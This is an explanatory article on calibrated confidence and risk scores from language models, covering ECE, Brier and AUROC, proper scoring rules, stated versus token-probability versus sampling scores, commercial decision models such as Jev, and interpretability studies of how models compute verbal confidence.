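# Calibrated risk and trust scores from language models, and how they are verified

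## What a risk or trust score claims

A score is a number within fixed bounds that a large language model, or a system built on one, attaches to an answer or a case. It can indicate how sure the model is of its answer, how likely a patient is to return to hospital, or how far a reader should trust a claim. People use scores to make decisions, such as accepting the answers with high scores and reading the others themselves, or putting a waiting list in order.

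Suppose a hospital pharmacist gives a model a discharge letter and asks whether the patient takes a blood thinner. The model answers yes, adds a confidence of 92 out of 100, and gives as its reason that the letter contains the words "apixaban 5 mg twice daily". The pharmacist might draw any of these conclusions:

- The number lies between 0 and 100, as the instructions required.
- Of every hundred answers that carry a 92, about 92 are correct.
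- Answers that carry a 92 are correct more often than answers that carry a 60.
- The letter really contains the quoted words, and they are enough to show that the patient takes the drug.
- The model arrived at its answer and its 92 because of those words.

Each of these can be false while the others are true. The quoted words may appear in the letter under the heading "stopped on admission", which makes the answer wrong even though the quotation is exact. Or the model may write 92 beside most of its answers, whatever the letter contains. In that case, the reason it gives describes the letter correctly but is not why it wrote 92.

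These claims also need different tests. A line of code can check whether the number is in range, and a text search can check whether the quotation appears in the letter. Judging whether the quotation proves the point requires a reader, or a second system acting as one. To find out what determined the number, someone has to change the letter and see whether the number changes. The claims about frequency and ranking can't be tested from this one output, because calibration and ranking can only be measured across a collection of scores with known outcomes.

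### Which event the number is about

Risk and trust scores differ in what they measure. A confidence score is the probability that the model's own answer is correct. An outcome risk score is the probability that something in the world happens or is true, such as a patient dying within thirty days or a news claim being true. A rating places something on a graded scale, such as severity or trustworthiness from 1 to 5, without specifying an event. "Trust score" can mean any of these, so a buyer can't tell from the label alone what to check.

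Confusing confidence with outcome risk can reverse a number's meaning. A model that answers "no, this patient will not be readmitted" with a confidence of 90 implies that the risk of readmission is 10. Good scores of the two kinds also look different. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) builds prediction tasks from a US census survey of about 3.2 million people. A model reads a few facts about a person, such as age and sex, and estimates the chance that the person's income is above 50,000 dollars. People who share those facts have different incomes, so even the best possible predictor would often give a middling number. On questions with settled answers, a model that knows the subject should have a confidence near 100 most of the time. Repeated scores of 55 indicate ignorance on such questions but may be exactly right for the income estimates.

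The probability that a model is correct can mean more than one thing. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes P(True), the probability that a particular answer is correct, from P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. A model can estimate P(IK) before it has produced an answer.

Weather forecasts show how people can misread a probability when the event is not clearly defined. Studies had found that the public misunderstood forecasts such as a 30% chance of rain, and some meteorologists wanted to drop the percentages. In 1980, Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues pointed out that those studies could not separate confusion about the probability from confusion about the event. Gigerenzer and colleagues later attributed most of the trouble to forecasters not telling people which class of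 events the percentage refers to. Frame reviewed surveys from 1980 and 2020 and reached much the same conclusion, that people can handle the probability but don't know how the event is defined. A score such as "Readmission risk: 30" is ambiguous in the same way until someone specifies which hospitals count and within how many days.

A severity rating of 4 out of 5 does not correspond to any expected frequency. If a developer divides it by 5 and stores 0.8, the result looks like a probability, but it does not mean that something should happen in 80% of those cases. Ratings can still be tested by checking whether clinicians give the same ratings or, once someone has chosen an outcome to compare, whether patients rated 4 do worse than patients rated 2.

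A statement that uses a word such as "likely" names an event but gives no number. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to state percentages, then had them answer with "high", "medium" or "low". Those words have no defined probabilities, so the paper tested only whether correct answers were given higher confidence words. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) treated each phrase as a distribution of probabilities, fitted to a survey of how radiologists understand it. This allows the phrases to be compared with how often the events occur, but it relies on an assumption about what the words mean to the people who use them.

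### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores and outcome risk scores do name an event, and there are two main things to ask of them. Calibration is the match between scores and frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Write *s* for the score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *y* for what happened, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Perfect calibration means that for every value *p*

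$$P(y = 1 \mid s = p) = p.$$

Discrimination is how well the scores rank true cases above false ones, regardless of their scale. Halving every score changes the calibration but not the ranking.

Three measures recur throughout the literature. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts *N* cases into groups *b* with similar scores, takes the gap in each group between the average score and the share of true cases, and averages the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

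$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|.$$

Papers compute expected calibration error (ECE) in different ways, so two ECE figures may not be comparable. Guo and colleagues divide the score scale into equal intervals, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of cases in each group. Other papers square the gaps between predicted and observed rates. Estimating ECE from few cases also introduces error.

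The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2.$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, looks only at order. Take every possible pair of one true case *i* and one false case *j*, count 1 if the true case has the higher score and one half if they tie, and average over all the pairs:

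$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_1 N_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\right).$$

Here *N*₁ and *N*₀ are the numbers of true and false cases. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5.

The measures can give very different results for the same scorer. For example, a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Scorer A gives every answer a score of 0.60, while Scorer B gives each of the six correct answers 0.99 and each of the four wrong ones 0.91.

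| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Scorer B | 0.358 | 0.331 | 1 |

Scorer A has a single group, with an average score of 0.60 and a success rate of 0.60, so its ECE is zero. It is also useless for deciding which answers to check: all 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are ties. Scorer B wins all 24 pairs. Both its scores fall in the top tenth of the scale, so with ten equal intervals they share a group, whose average score of 0.958 is 0.358 above the success rate. (With a group for each value the ECE would be 0.370.)

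So neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other. Scorer A is less artificial than it looks. Cruz and colleagues point out that a model that gives every case the population's average rate is calibrated by definition. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) similarly notes in a footnote that a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always states 50% has a perfect ECE.

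The Brier score mixes the two properties, and a little algebra separates them. Among cases that all have the same score *s*, of which a share *f* are true, the mean squared difference is

$$f(1-s)^2 + (1-f)s^2 = (s-f)^2 + f(1-f).$$

The term (*s* − *f*)² is the calibration error. The term *f*(1 − *f*) is the error that remains even with perfect calibration, and it is zero only when every case with that score turns out the same way. All of Scorer A's 0.24 comes from the second term, and all of Scorer B's 0.331 is calibration error. A has the better Brier score, but B's scores contain far more information. Anyone with a set of marked answers could discover that B gives 0.99 to right answers and 0.91 to wrong ones, and relabel those scores 1 and 0. Relabelling can't improve A because it gives every answer the same score.

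### Two recent measurements

A current model behaved somewhat like Scorer B when researchers asked it about its own mathematical ability. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from August 2026 in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, with a probability for each. The model then worked on them for some weeks. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The stated probabilities averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, a rate of 0.103.

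The ECE was 0.513, which equals the average score minus the success rate because the scores were too high in every group. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from assigning 0.5 to every problem or the 0.093 from assigning the true success rate to all 87. But the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a probability of 0.75 or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time could have used the scores to choose which problems to try first, but not as estimates of the chance of success.

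The evidence for the ranking is weaker than the evidence for the overconfidence. It rests on only nine successes, several of which share a method of proof, and it depends on what counts as a success. Two further answers exploited conditions missing from the wording of the question, so they solved the problem as written but not the one mathematicians had in mind. On the 92 problems that were open when the model gave its scores, counting those two answers as failures instead of successes raises the AUROC from 0.660 to 0.718 without any change in the scores. The model is overconfident however those answers are counted. The design ruled out scores below 0.50, which guaranteed a large error once the success rate turned out to be one in ten, but the model itself picked the problems and judged that each had at least an even chance of success.

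ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, and asked for a number from 0 to 100 with each answer. With four options, a guesser who always states 25 can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. On questions that no model could know the answer to, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, the better models stated about 25 and were right more often than that, so miscalibration also runs towards too little confidence.

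The paper's main finding, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, is weaker than it sounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, and its Brier score of 0.103 equals, to three decimals, that of Claude Opus 4.6, which the paper ranks as best calibrated. The Brier score also depends on more than calibration, as the algebra above shows. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores for competing forecasters are directly comparable only over the same set of situations. Two models that answer the same 200 questions get different ones right, so the outcomes their confidence scores predict are different. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 0.9 gets a Brier score of 0.09, while a model that is right half the time and always states 0.5 gets 0.25, even though the two are equally well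 calibrated.

### Proper scoring rules

Still, the Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, unlike ECE. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who cares only about the score has no reason to report a probability higher or lower than the one they believe.

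The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. Let the event have true probability *q* and let the forecaster report *p*. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster has no influence on *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* = *q*.

Many reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. For example, using the distance between report and outcome without squaring it rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who believes that rain has a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), but only 0.40 for reporting that rain is certain. ECE fails too, because it does not penalize a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones but reports the yearly average every morning. Accordingly, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, use a grouped calibration error to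 summarize their charts and note that it is not a proper scoring rule.

Propriety concerns only a scoring rule's incentives. Under a proper rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, even if they know very little. Developers also use proper rules in training for this reason.

### Where the methods came from

Most of these ideas come from weather forecasting. Papers on weighting forecasts and on giving the chance of rain as a percentage appeared in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1906 and 1920. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau were studying the scoring system instead of the weather, and he proposed a score intended to be impossible to game. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19, while someone who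 said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice what the current formula would give.) In what would now be called a calibration check, he also compared 85 forecasts with how often rain had followed, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. Gneiting and Raftery trace the term "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the theory became a general method for judging forecasts during the 1970s, with uses in economics and psychology.

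Guo and colleagues made calibration a concern for modern neural networks in 2017. They compared a small image classifier of a 1990s design with a much deeper, more recent one. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

Researchers have tested whether language models can judge their own answers. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and that they could propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Models trained to predict which questions they could answer could also do so to some extent on new kinds of task, but their predictions there were poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues took these probabilities from inside the model, whereas Lin and colleagues, in the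 same year, trained GPT-3 to write its confidence as text. They used addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with the model's own success rate on problems of that type, and then tested it on different problems. On questions with several right answers, the written confidence had a mean squared error of 0.220, against 0.374 for the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. On multiplication and division, the written confidence had the higher error, 0.155 against 0.104, and did no better than giving every answer the same confidence.

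Tian and colleagues asked five chat models, including GPT-4, to state their confidence in their answers, without training them to do so. They compared this stated confidence with how often each model repeated an answer over ten attempts. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for its repetition rate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the repetition rate had the lower ECE, 0.350 compared with 0.445 for stated confidence, but scores that are off by 0.35 on average are still a poor guide to a model's mistakes.

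## Four ways to get a number out of a model

A developer can get a score from a model in four main ways: ask the model to write a number, compute one from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, sample the answer many times and count how often it recurs, or pass the answer to a separate scorer. Tian and colleagues compared the first method with the third. The methods differ in how much computation and access to the model they require, and in which mistakes they miss.

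### Asking the model for a number

A stated score needs only a prompt. Tian and colleagues prompt the model for its best guess and the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the guess is correct. The model writes the guess after the label "Guess:" and the number after "Probability:", and a few lines of code extract the number. Some developers let the model answer first and ask for its confidence in a second request. Both versions take little compute and work with commercial models that give customers only text.

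Some of the failures occur because no score can be read from the reply. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected stated scores from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of questions, Ministral 3 8B often hit the length limit before giving the probability, so they dropped about a tenth of its replies. When they asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, Llama 3 8B left out the label so often that they could keep only 26% of its replies.

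The numbers that models do give are high and tend to cluster around a few round values. The five models' numbers averaged 0.913 for correct answers and 0.813 for wrong ones.

To find out what a stated score responds to, Kim and Kang also supplied answers themselves. They placed an answer after "Guess:" as though the model had produced it, and let the model write only the probability. When they put the model's own answer back in this way, the average stated score moved by 0.022 at most, so the procedure itself does little. An answer that belonged to some other question got 0.183 on average, which shows that the number can fall. But among answers that suited the question, being right made little difference:

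| Answers compared, for the same question | Average difference in stated score |
|---|---|
| Correct answer minus another model's wrong answer | +0.056 |
| Correct answer minus the model's own wrong answer | −0.008 |
| The model's own wrong answer minus another model's wrong answer | +0.044 |
| Usual form of a correct answer minus an alternative form | +0.114 |

When a correct answer was paired with another model's wrong one, both got the same number in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got the higher number in 22%. How an answer was written affected the number more than whether it was correct. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, lists several accepted forms of each answer. When Kim and Kang supplied the first alternative form instead of the usual one, the wrong answers scored 0.019 higher than the correct ones.

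This seems to conflict with another of their results. On the models' own answers, the stated scores had an AUROC of 0.702, well above chance. But AUROC compares answers to different questions, while the table compares answers to the same question. Much of the ranking may therefore come from telling easy questions from hard ones. That helps in deciding which answers to check, but much less in choosing between two candidate answers to the same question.

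### Computing a score from token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, the logit $\ell_v$, for every token *v* in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}.$$

Suppose an answer consists of *L* tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₗ and follows some text *x*. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but that product shrinks as answers get longer. Kim and Kang use the geometric mean instead, which corrects for length:

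$$c_{\text{tok}} = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p(t_j \mid x, t_{<j})\right)^{1/L}.$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.405 and a token score of 0.74. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed these probabilities to write the answer. However, the probabilities aren't available to users of many commercial models.

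The score measures the probability of a string of words, which is not the same as the probability that the string is true. A model may put nearly all its probability on a patient taking one particular drug but split it between "apixaban" and the brand name "Eliquis", so that both strings look doubtful.

Fixed answer options remove that problem but leave a choice of formula. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, gives each option $a_i$ a score $s_i$, either the sum or the average of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and applies the softmax function across the *K* options:

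$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{s_m}}.$$

If an option's score is based on the sum of its token log-probabilities, it is the option's probability divided by the total for all the options. If it is based on their average, the same calculation uses the geometric mean of each option's token probabilities. The two scores can differ widely. If two options have four tokens each, and every token has a probability of 0.8 in the first option and 0.2 in the second, the first option scores 0.996 with the sum and 0.80 with the average.

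Another route is P(True), the measure from Kadavath and colleagues. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the word "True" at the point where the reply would begin. Phalod adds up the different spellings of each word, such as "True" and "TRUE", in a set *T* for true and a set *F* for false:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in T} e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{v \in T} e^{\ell_v} + \sum_{v \in F} e^{\ell_v}}.$$

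Counting one spelling of each word, a logit of 2.0 for "True" and 0.5 for "False" gives a P(True) of 0.82. This method needs a second pass through the model, and Phalod tested whether that pass is worthwhile in five small open models on multiple-choice questions. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.886 with P(True), against 0.555 with the softmax of averages. On TruthfulQA, it rose only from 0.593 to 0.667. TinyLlama fell from 0.562 to 0.363 on TruthfulQA, which is worse than chance, so it tended to give its wrong answers the higher P(True). A smaller Qwen model scored 0.548 or 0.620 on the same questions, depending on how Phalod worded the request to check the answer. The softmax of sums, which needs no second pass, was often the better choice on TruthfulQA. These models are small and some are several years old, so the results are weak evidence about current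 ones, but they show that P(True) does not always improve on the probabilities the developer already has.

### Why studies disagree about stated and token scores

Published comparisons conflict. Tian and colleagues mostly found stated scores better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. In 2024, Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities worked better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that agreement between samples worked better than stated confidence.

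Kim and Kang found that the text *x* that comes before the answer is a large source of disagreement. A token score is the probability of an answer given the text before it. Some studies use only the question as that text, while others use the prompt that asked for an answer and a confidence.

Their experiment isolates this choice. They ran the five models on four sets of questions (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, science questions and four school and general subjects), which gives 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. Every answer came from the prompt of Tian and colleagues, together with its stated score. Kim and Kang then fixed the answer, the stated score and the verdict on whether the answer was right, and recomputed only the token score, with different text in front of the same answer:

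| Text before the answer | Mean token score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question ending in "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Bare question, with "Answer:" opening the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Prompt that produced the answer, with "Guess:" opening the reply | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The stated scores, which are the same whichever prompt is used to compute the token scores, had an average ECE of 0.433 and an AUROC of 0.702. So they rank the answers better than token scores computed after a bare question, but worse than token scores computed after the prompt that produced the answer.

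The averages in the ECE column barely change because large movements in opposite directions mostly cancel out. The token score was too low in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question, and too high in all 20 after the full prompt. In a typical setting, the ECEs of the stated score and the token score differed by 0.304 after the bare question, and switching to the full prompt moved that gap by 0.287. The better method changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only cases where the 95% intervals excluded a tie both before and after the switch. For AUROC, the gap was 0.145 and the shift was 0.189, and the better method again changed in 8 settings by the same criterion.

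Whether the full prompt raised or lowered ECE depended on how hard the questions were. It gave the better calibrated token score in 8 of the 10 settings where the model got more than half the questions right, and in none of the settings where it got fewer than half right. Scores that are always low look well calibrated only on hard questions, and scores that are always high look well calibrated only on easy ones. Two research groups could therefore use the same model and formula and reach opposite conclusions because one chose harder questions.

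The request for a confidence causes little of the shift. When Kim and Kang built the prompt up one piece at a time, adding that request raised the token scores but changed their AUROC by only −0.002. The largest step, a gain of 0.109, came from an instruction to give only a short guess and no full sentence. Kim and Kang don't credit the shift to any single piece, because the size of each step depends on the order in which the pieces are added. But a plausible explanation for the largest step is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a sentence, so a two-word answer is improbable whether or not it is right. The multiple-choice version of the experiment fits that explanation. Its plain prompt already asks for only a letter, and the AUROC shift averaged just 0.043, with no flips.

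The full prompt also favours answers that the model wrote in response to it. Kim and Kang compared these with answers the same models had given to the same questions under a different prompt. The two sets got nearly the same token scores after the bare question, but after the full prompt, the answers written in response to it scored 0.187 higher. A threshold that works for a model's own answers will therefore reject too many answers from elsewhere. Recalibration also transfers poorly between prompts. When Kim and Kang corrected scores from the bare question, a correction fitted to scores from the full prompt gave a Brier score about 0.12 higher than one fitted to scores from the bare question.

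Some evaluations make the cruder mistake of computing the token score of the reference answer from the answer key. This raised the AUROC after the full prompt from 0.757 to 0.783, which makes the method look better. But the method can't be used in practice, because the reference answer isn't available when a confidence score is needed.

The other choices that Kim and Kang varied mattered less, or mattered only with some prompts. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer changed the ECE gap by 0.181 after the bare question but by 0.005 after the full prompt. Switching between estimators of calibration error changed it by at most 0.027. The effect of the preceding text was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, as in the main five. It was about half as large in base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants.

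This could explain some of the published disagreement. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve comparisons covering fifteen methods. Nine methods took their probabilities under a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six under one that did. For four of the fifteen, the original paper did not give the full prompt. Kim and Kang did not rerun the earlier studies, so they showed that such differences are big enough to reverse a conclusion, but not that they reversed any particular one. Their experiment also covers only short answers in English from open models that did not reason first. Some of the disagreement has a simpler cause. Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities and instead measured how often an answer appeared in ten samples, so their result is not strictly about token scores.

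Anyone who uses a token score to decide whether to send out the model's own answer should compute and test the score after the prompt that produced the answer.

### Counting repeated answers

An agreement score requires no access to probabilities. The developer sends the same question *N* times, with the randomness of the model's word choice switched on, and counts how many of the sampled answers $a_i$ match the answer $\hat{a}$ that the system is going to give:

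$$c_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i \text{ matches } \hat{a}].$$

If seven of ten sampled answers are "apixaban", the score is 0.7. The brand name "Eliquis" can count as a match, so this method handles answers with several wordings better than token scores do. It needs a way to decide which answers match, which is easy for a drug name or a number but hard for a paragraph of advice.

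Each additional sample takes more computation, and precision improves slowly. An answer that the model gives 70% of the time has a standard error of 0.14 with ten samples and 0.05 with a hundred. More samples only make the estimate of how often the model gives an answer more precise. If the model has learned a popular misconception, it will repeat it every time, and the misconception will get a perfect confidence score. This is presumably why repetition rates did so badly on TruthfulQA in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

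*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* addresses this with a method called DINCO, for Distractor-Normalized Coherence. Its starting point is that models are suggestible: shown a claim about which they know little, they tend to endorse it. The paper finds more of this suggestibility on claims where the model's accuracy is lower. So DINCO has the model generate alternatives to its own answer, asks for a stated score for each one separately, and divides the score of the answer by the total. Write *c*(*a*) for the stated score of the answer and *c*(*d*ⱼ) for those of the alternatives. In its basic form the calculation is

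$$c_{\text{norm}}(a) = \frac{c(a)}{c(a) + \sum_j c(d_j)}.$$

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.90 in its answer. If it also states 0.85 and 0.75 for two mutually exclusive alternatives, the normalized score is 0.36. If it states 0.10 and 0.05 for them, the normalized score is 0.86. Only the second set of scores supports the original 0.90. The correction targets the weakness that Kim and Kang found with supplied answers, where a correct answer and a plausible wrong one got almost the same number.

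DINCO then combines the normalized score with an agreement score, since the two can differ. A model may give the same answer every time and still endorse competing answers when shown them. With ten runs, DINCO did better than an agreement score with a hundred, so the alternatives add information that more sampling does not. The method depends on the alternatives conflicting with the answer. If one merely rewords it, normalization lowers the score even when the answer is correct. And if the model never generates the correct answer, normalization can't account for it.

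### Passing the answer to a separate scorer

A different model can score the answer. In the simplest arrangement, a second language model receives the question, the answer and any source document, and returns a verdict and a probability. That probability is also a stated score, though for another model's answer, and it can fail in the same ways.

In the autumn of 2026, several companies began selling decision models, which are specialized scorers for this kind of task. A decision model reads text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, but writes no free text. Gosthipaty and Lysandre (2026), in *Decision Models in Hugging Face*, give the example of a customer who complains of a double charge and wants a refund today. The support system has to determine which team should handle the message, how urgent it is and whether the customer is asking for a refund, none of which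 requires a written reply.

The startup TypeSafe AI released Jev, the model that started the category, on 14 September. The company's announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), describes it as "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out". The developer sends the "state", which is the text or record to judge, along with one or more questions. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) explains the three types of question. A yes-or-no question returns a number between 0 and 1. A choice question returns a probability for every option, along with a confidence. A score question returns a rating, not a probability, on a scale whose levels the developer has described.

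Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, and Almeida gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. Liquid AI, Cloudflare, Perplexity and OpenAI quickly followed with decision models of their own, and in October Microsoft released one for routing, classification and verification (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*).

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these products with gpt-6-sol, an ordinary OpenAI model prompted for a verdict and a probability. Each request to a decision model contained the answer to check, a definition of the error and a criterion for each of the two labels. The model returned a probability for each label, and the two added up to 1. Checking all 9,852 items cost $30.80 with gpt-6-sol and between $0.21 and $2.59 with the decision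 models. Gpt-6-sol took 2.1 seconds per item, while the decision models averaged between a quarter and half a second.

Jev can only return labels the developer has allowed, so Almeida's claim that it "can't hallucinate" is true in a narrow sense, but the label can still be wrong. Liu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty answers a judge catches and the share of sound ones it passes. Jev scored 82.5% at checking answers against a source document, close to gpt-6-sol's 82.7%, but 61.8% at checking whether answers had followed instructions, where gpt-6-sol scored 78.9%. Jev also missed 81% of the contradictions in one set of step-by-step arguments.

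The company also says that Jev's probabilities are calibrated. Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that this can't be true for every customer. Two companies may get the same probability of spam for the same email but receive quite different mail overall, so 70% of the emails scored 0.7 may be spam at one company and a different share at the other. The objection would fail if the text determined the true probability in the same way everywhere and the model knew that probability, but no model is that good, and whether a message is unwanted often depends on facts outside it. Molas recommends treating the outputs as raw scores and recalibrating them on one's own labelled cases, which is sound advice whatever the company claims.

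A decision model writes no text, so it gives no reasons for its score. If a product shows an explanation beside the score, that explanation must come from another model, and it cannot be a report of how the decision model arrived at its number.

TypeSafe has not published Jev's design. Hume (2026), in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*, sent it 10,000 requests and inferred that it reads its probabilities directly from the internal state of a language model. This is an outsider's reconstruction, but if it is right, Jev is a large commercial version of a method that researchers already used: a small predictor trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each token and each layer. For an activation vector *h*, the predictor can be as simple as

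$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where a developer fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to answers already marked right or wrong. Once fitted, it costs next to nothing to run. It does need a model with open internals and a supply of marked answers, and it may not carry over to new kinds of question, as Kadavath and colleagues found when they trained models to predict what they could answer.

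### How a stated score arises inside the model

Predictors of this kind also help explain the stated score. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against two possible explanations of why a model writes "90%": that it is only putting its token probabilities into words, and that it makes up the number on the spot because the prompt requires one.

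The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, on trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break and a request for a confidence rating, in that order. A language model processes text from left to right, so nothing it computes at the line break can depend on the request that follows. If the activations at the line break control the rating, the model must have evaluated its answer before it processed the request.

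To test this, they computed the direction in which activations differ between high and low ratings, and pushed the activations at the line break along it. The rating rose or fell with the direction of the push. The same push at the next token had no effect. At the colon just before the rating it worked again, but in later layers of the network. The effect peaked in layers 30 to 35 at the colon, compared with layers 21 to 25 at the line break. One would expect this order if the model stores an evaluation at the line break and retrieves it when writing the rating.

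Kumaran and colleagues transplanted activations between questions to test whether the line break holds a rating or only information about the answer, from which the model works out a rating afterwards. When they inserted the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the rating fell, even though the text of the question and answer had not changed. Transplants between two questions with similar ratings had no such directional effect. The researchers also erased the information in the answer's own tokens, which sent the rating to the lowest category. Restoring only the line break then brought back part of the original rating.

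Finally, they cut connections inside the model, using a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When they prevented the final colon from drawing on the question and the answer, about 10% of the ratings changed, no more than when they cut an irrelevant connection. Cutting the colon off from the line break changed about 21%, and cutting the line break off from the answer changed about 20%, in earlier layers. The information appears to run from the answer to the line break, and then to the rating.

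These effects are partial. Cutting the connection to the line break left most ratings unchanged, and with a longer prompt it had no effect, perhaps because the information also travels through the hundred or so tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues call the stored evaluation the dominant route but not the only one. They found the same general pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, which reasons before it answers, although in Magistral disrupting the line break alone had little effect.

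The stored evaluation also contains information that the token probabilities do not. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Interventions at the position that produces the first word of the answer did not change the rating. Stated and token scores therefore carry partly different information, so a system that can obtain both has some reason to use both.

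According to Kumaran and colleagues, the model stores an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. This may explain the results with supplied answers. The name of the wrong French king fits a question about French kings nearly as well as the right one and gets nearly the same number, while the name of a chemical element does neither. This connection is a conjecture, because the two studies used different models.

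None of this accounts for why the numbers are so high. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that raise them in two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. To measure a model's leaning before it writes a number, they took the average logit of a set *H* of high numbers, from 70 to 99, and subtracted the average for a set *L* of low ones, from 0 to 30:

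$$\text{leaning} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} \ell_c - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} \ell_c.$$

Zhao and colleagues then took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the true one, and measured how its leaning towards high numbers changed. In some cases the true answer made the model much less confident. They used those cases to trace which components were responsible, and found a small group, mostly in the middle and later layers, that was largely the same across question sets. Removing 3,000 of the more than half a million connections in each network eliminated 74% to 79% of the leaning.

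Their choice of cases calls for some caution. A model that is more confident in its own mistake than in the truth is favoring its own answer as well as being generally overconfident, and the components they found may contribute to both. Still, when they weakened the influence of these components on all questions, not just the selected ones, the stated scores fell across the board. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the Qwen model's ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111, and in a check on the 7-billion-parameter version it fell from 0.647 to 0.068.

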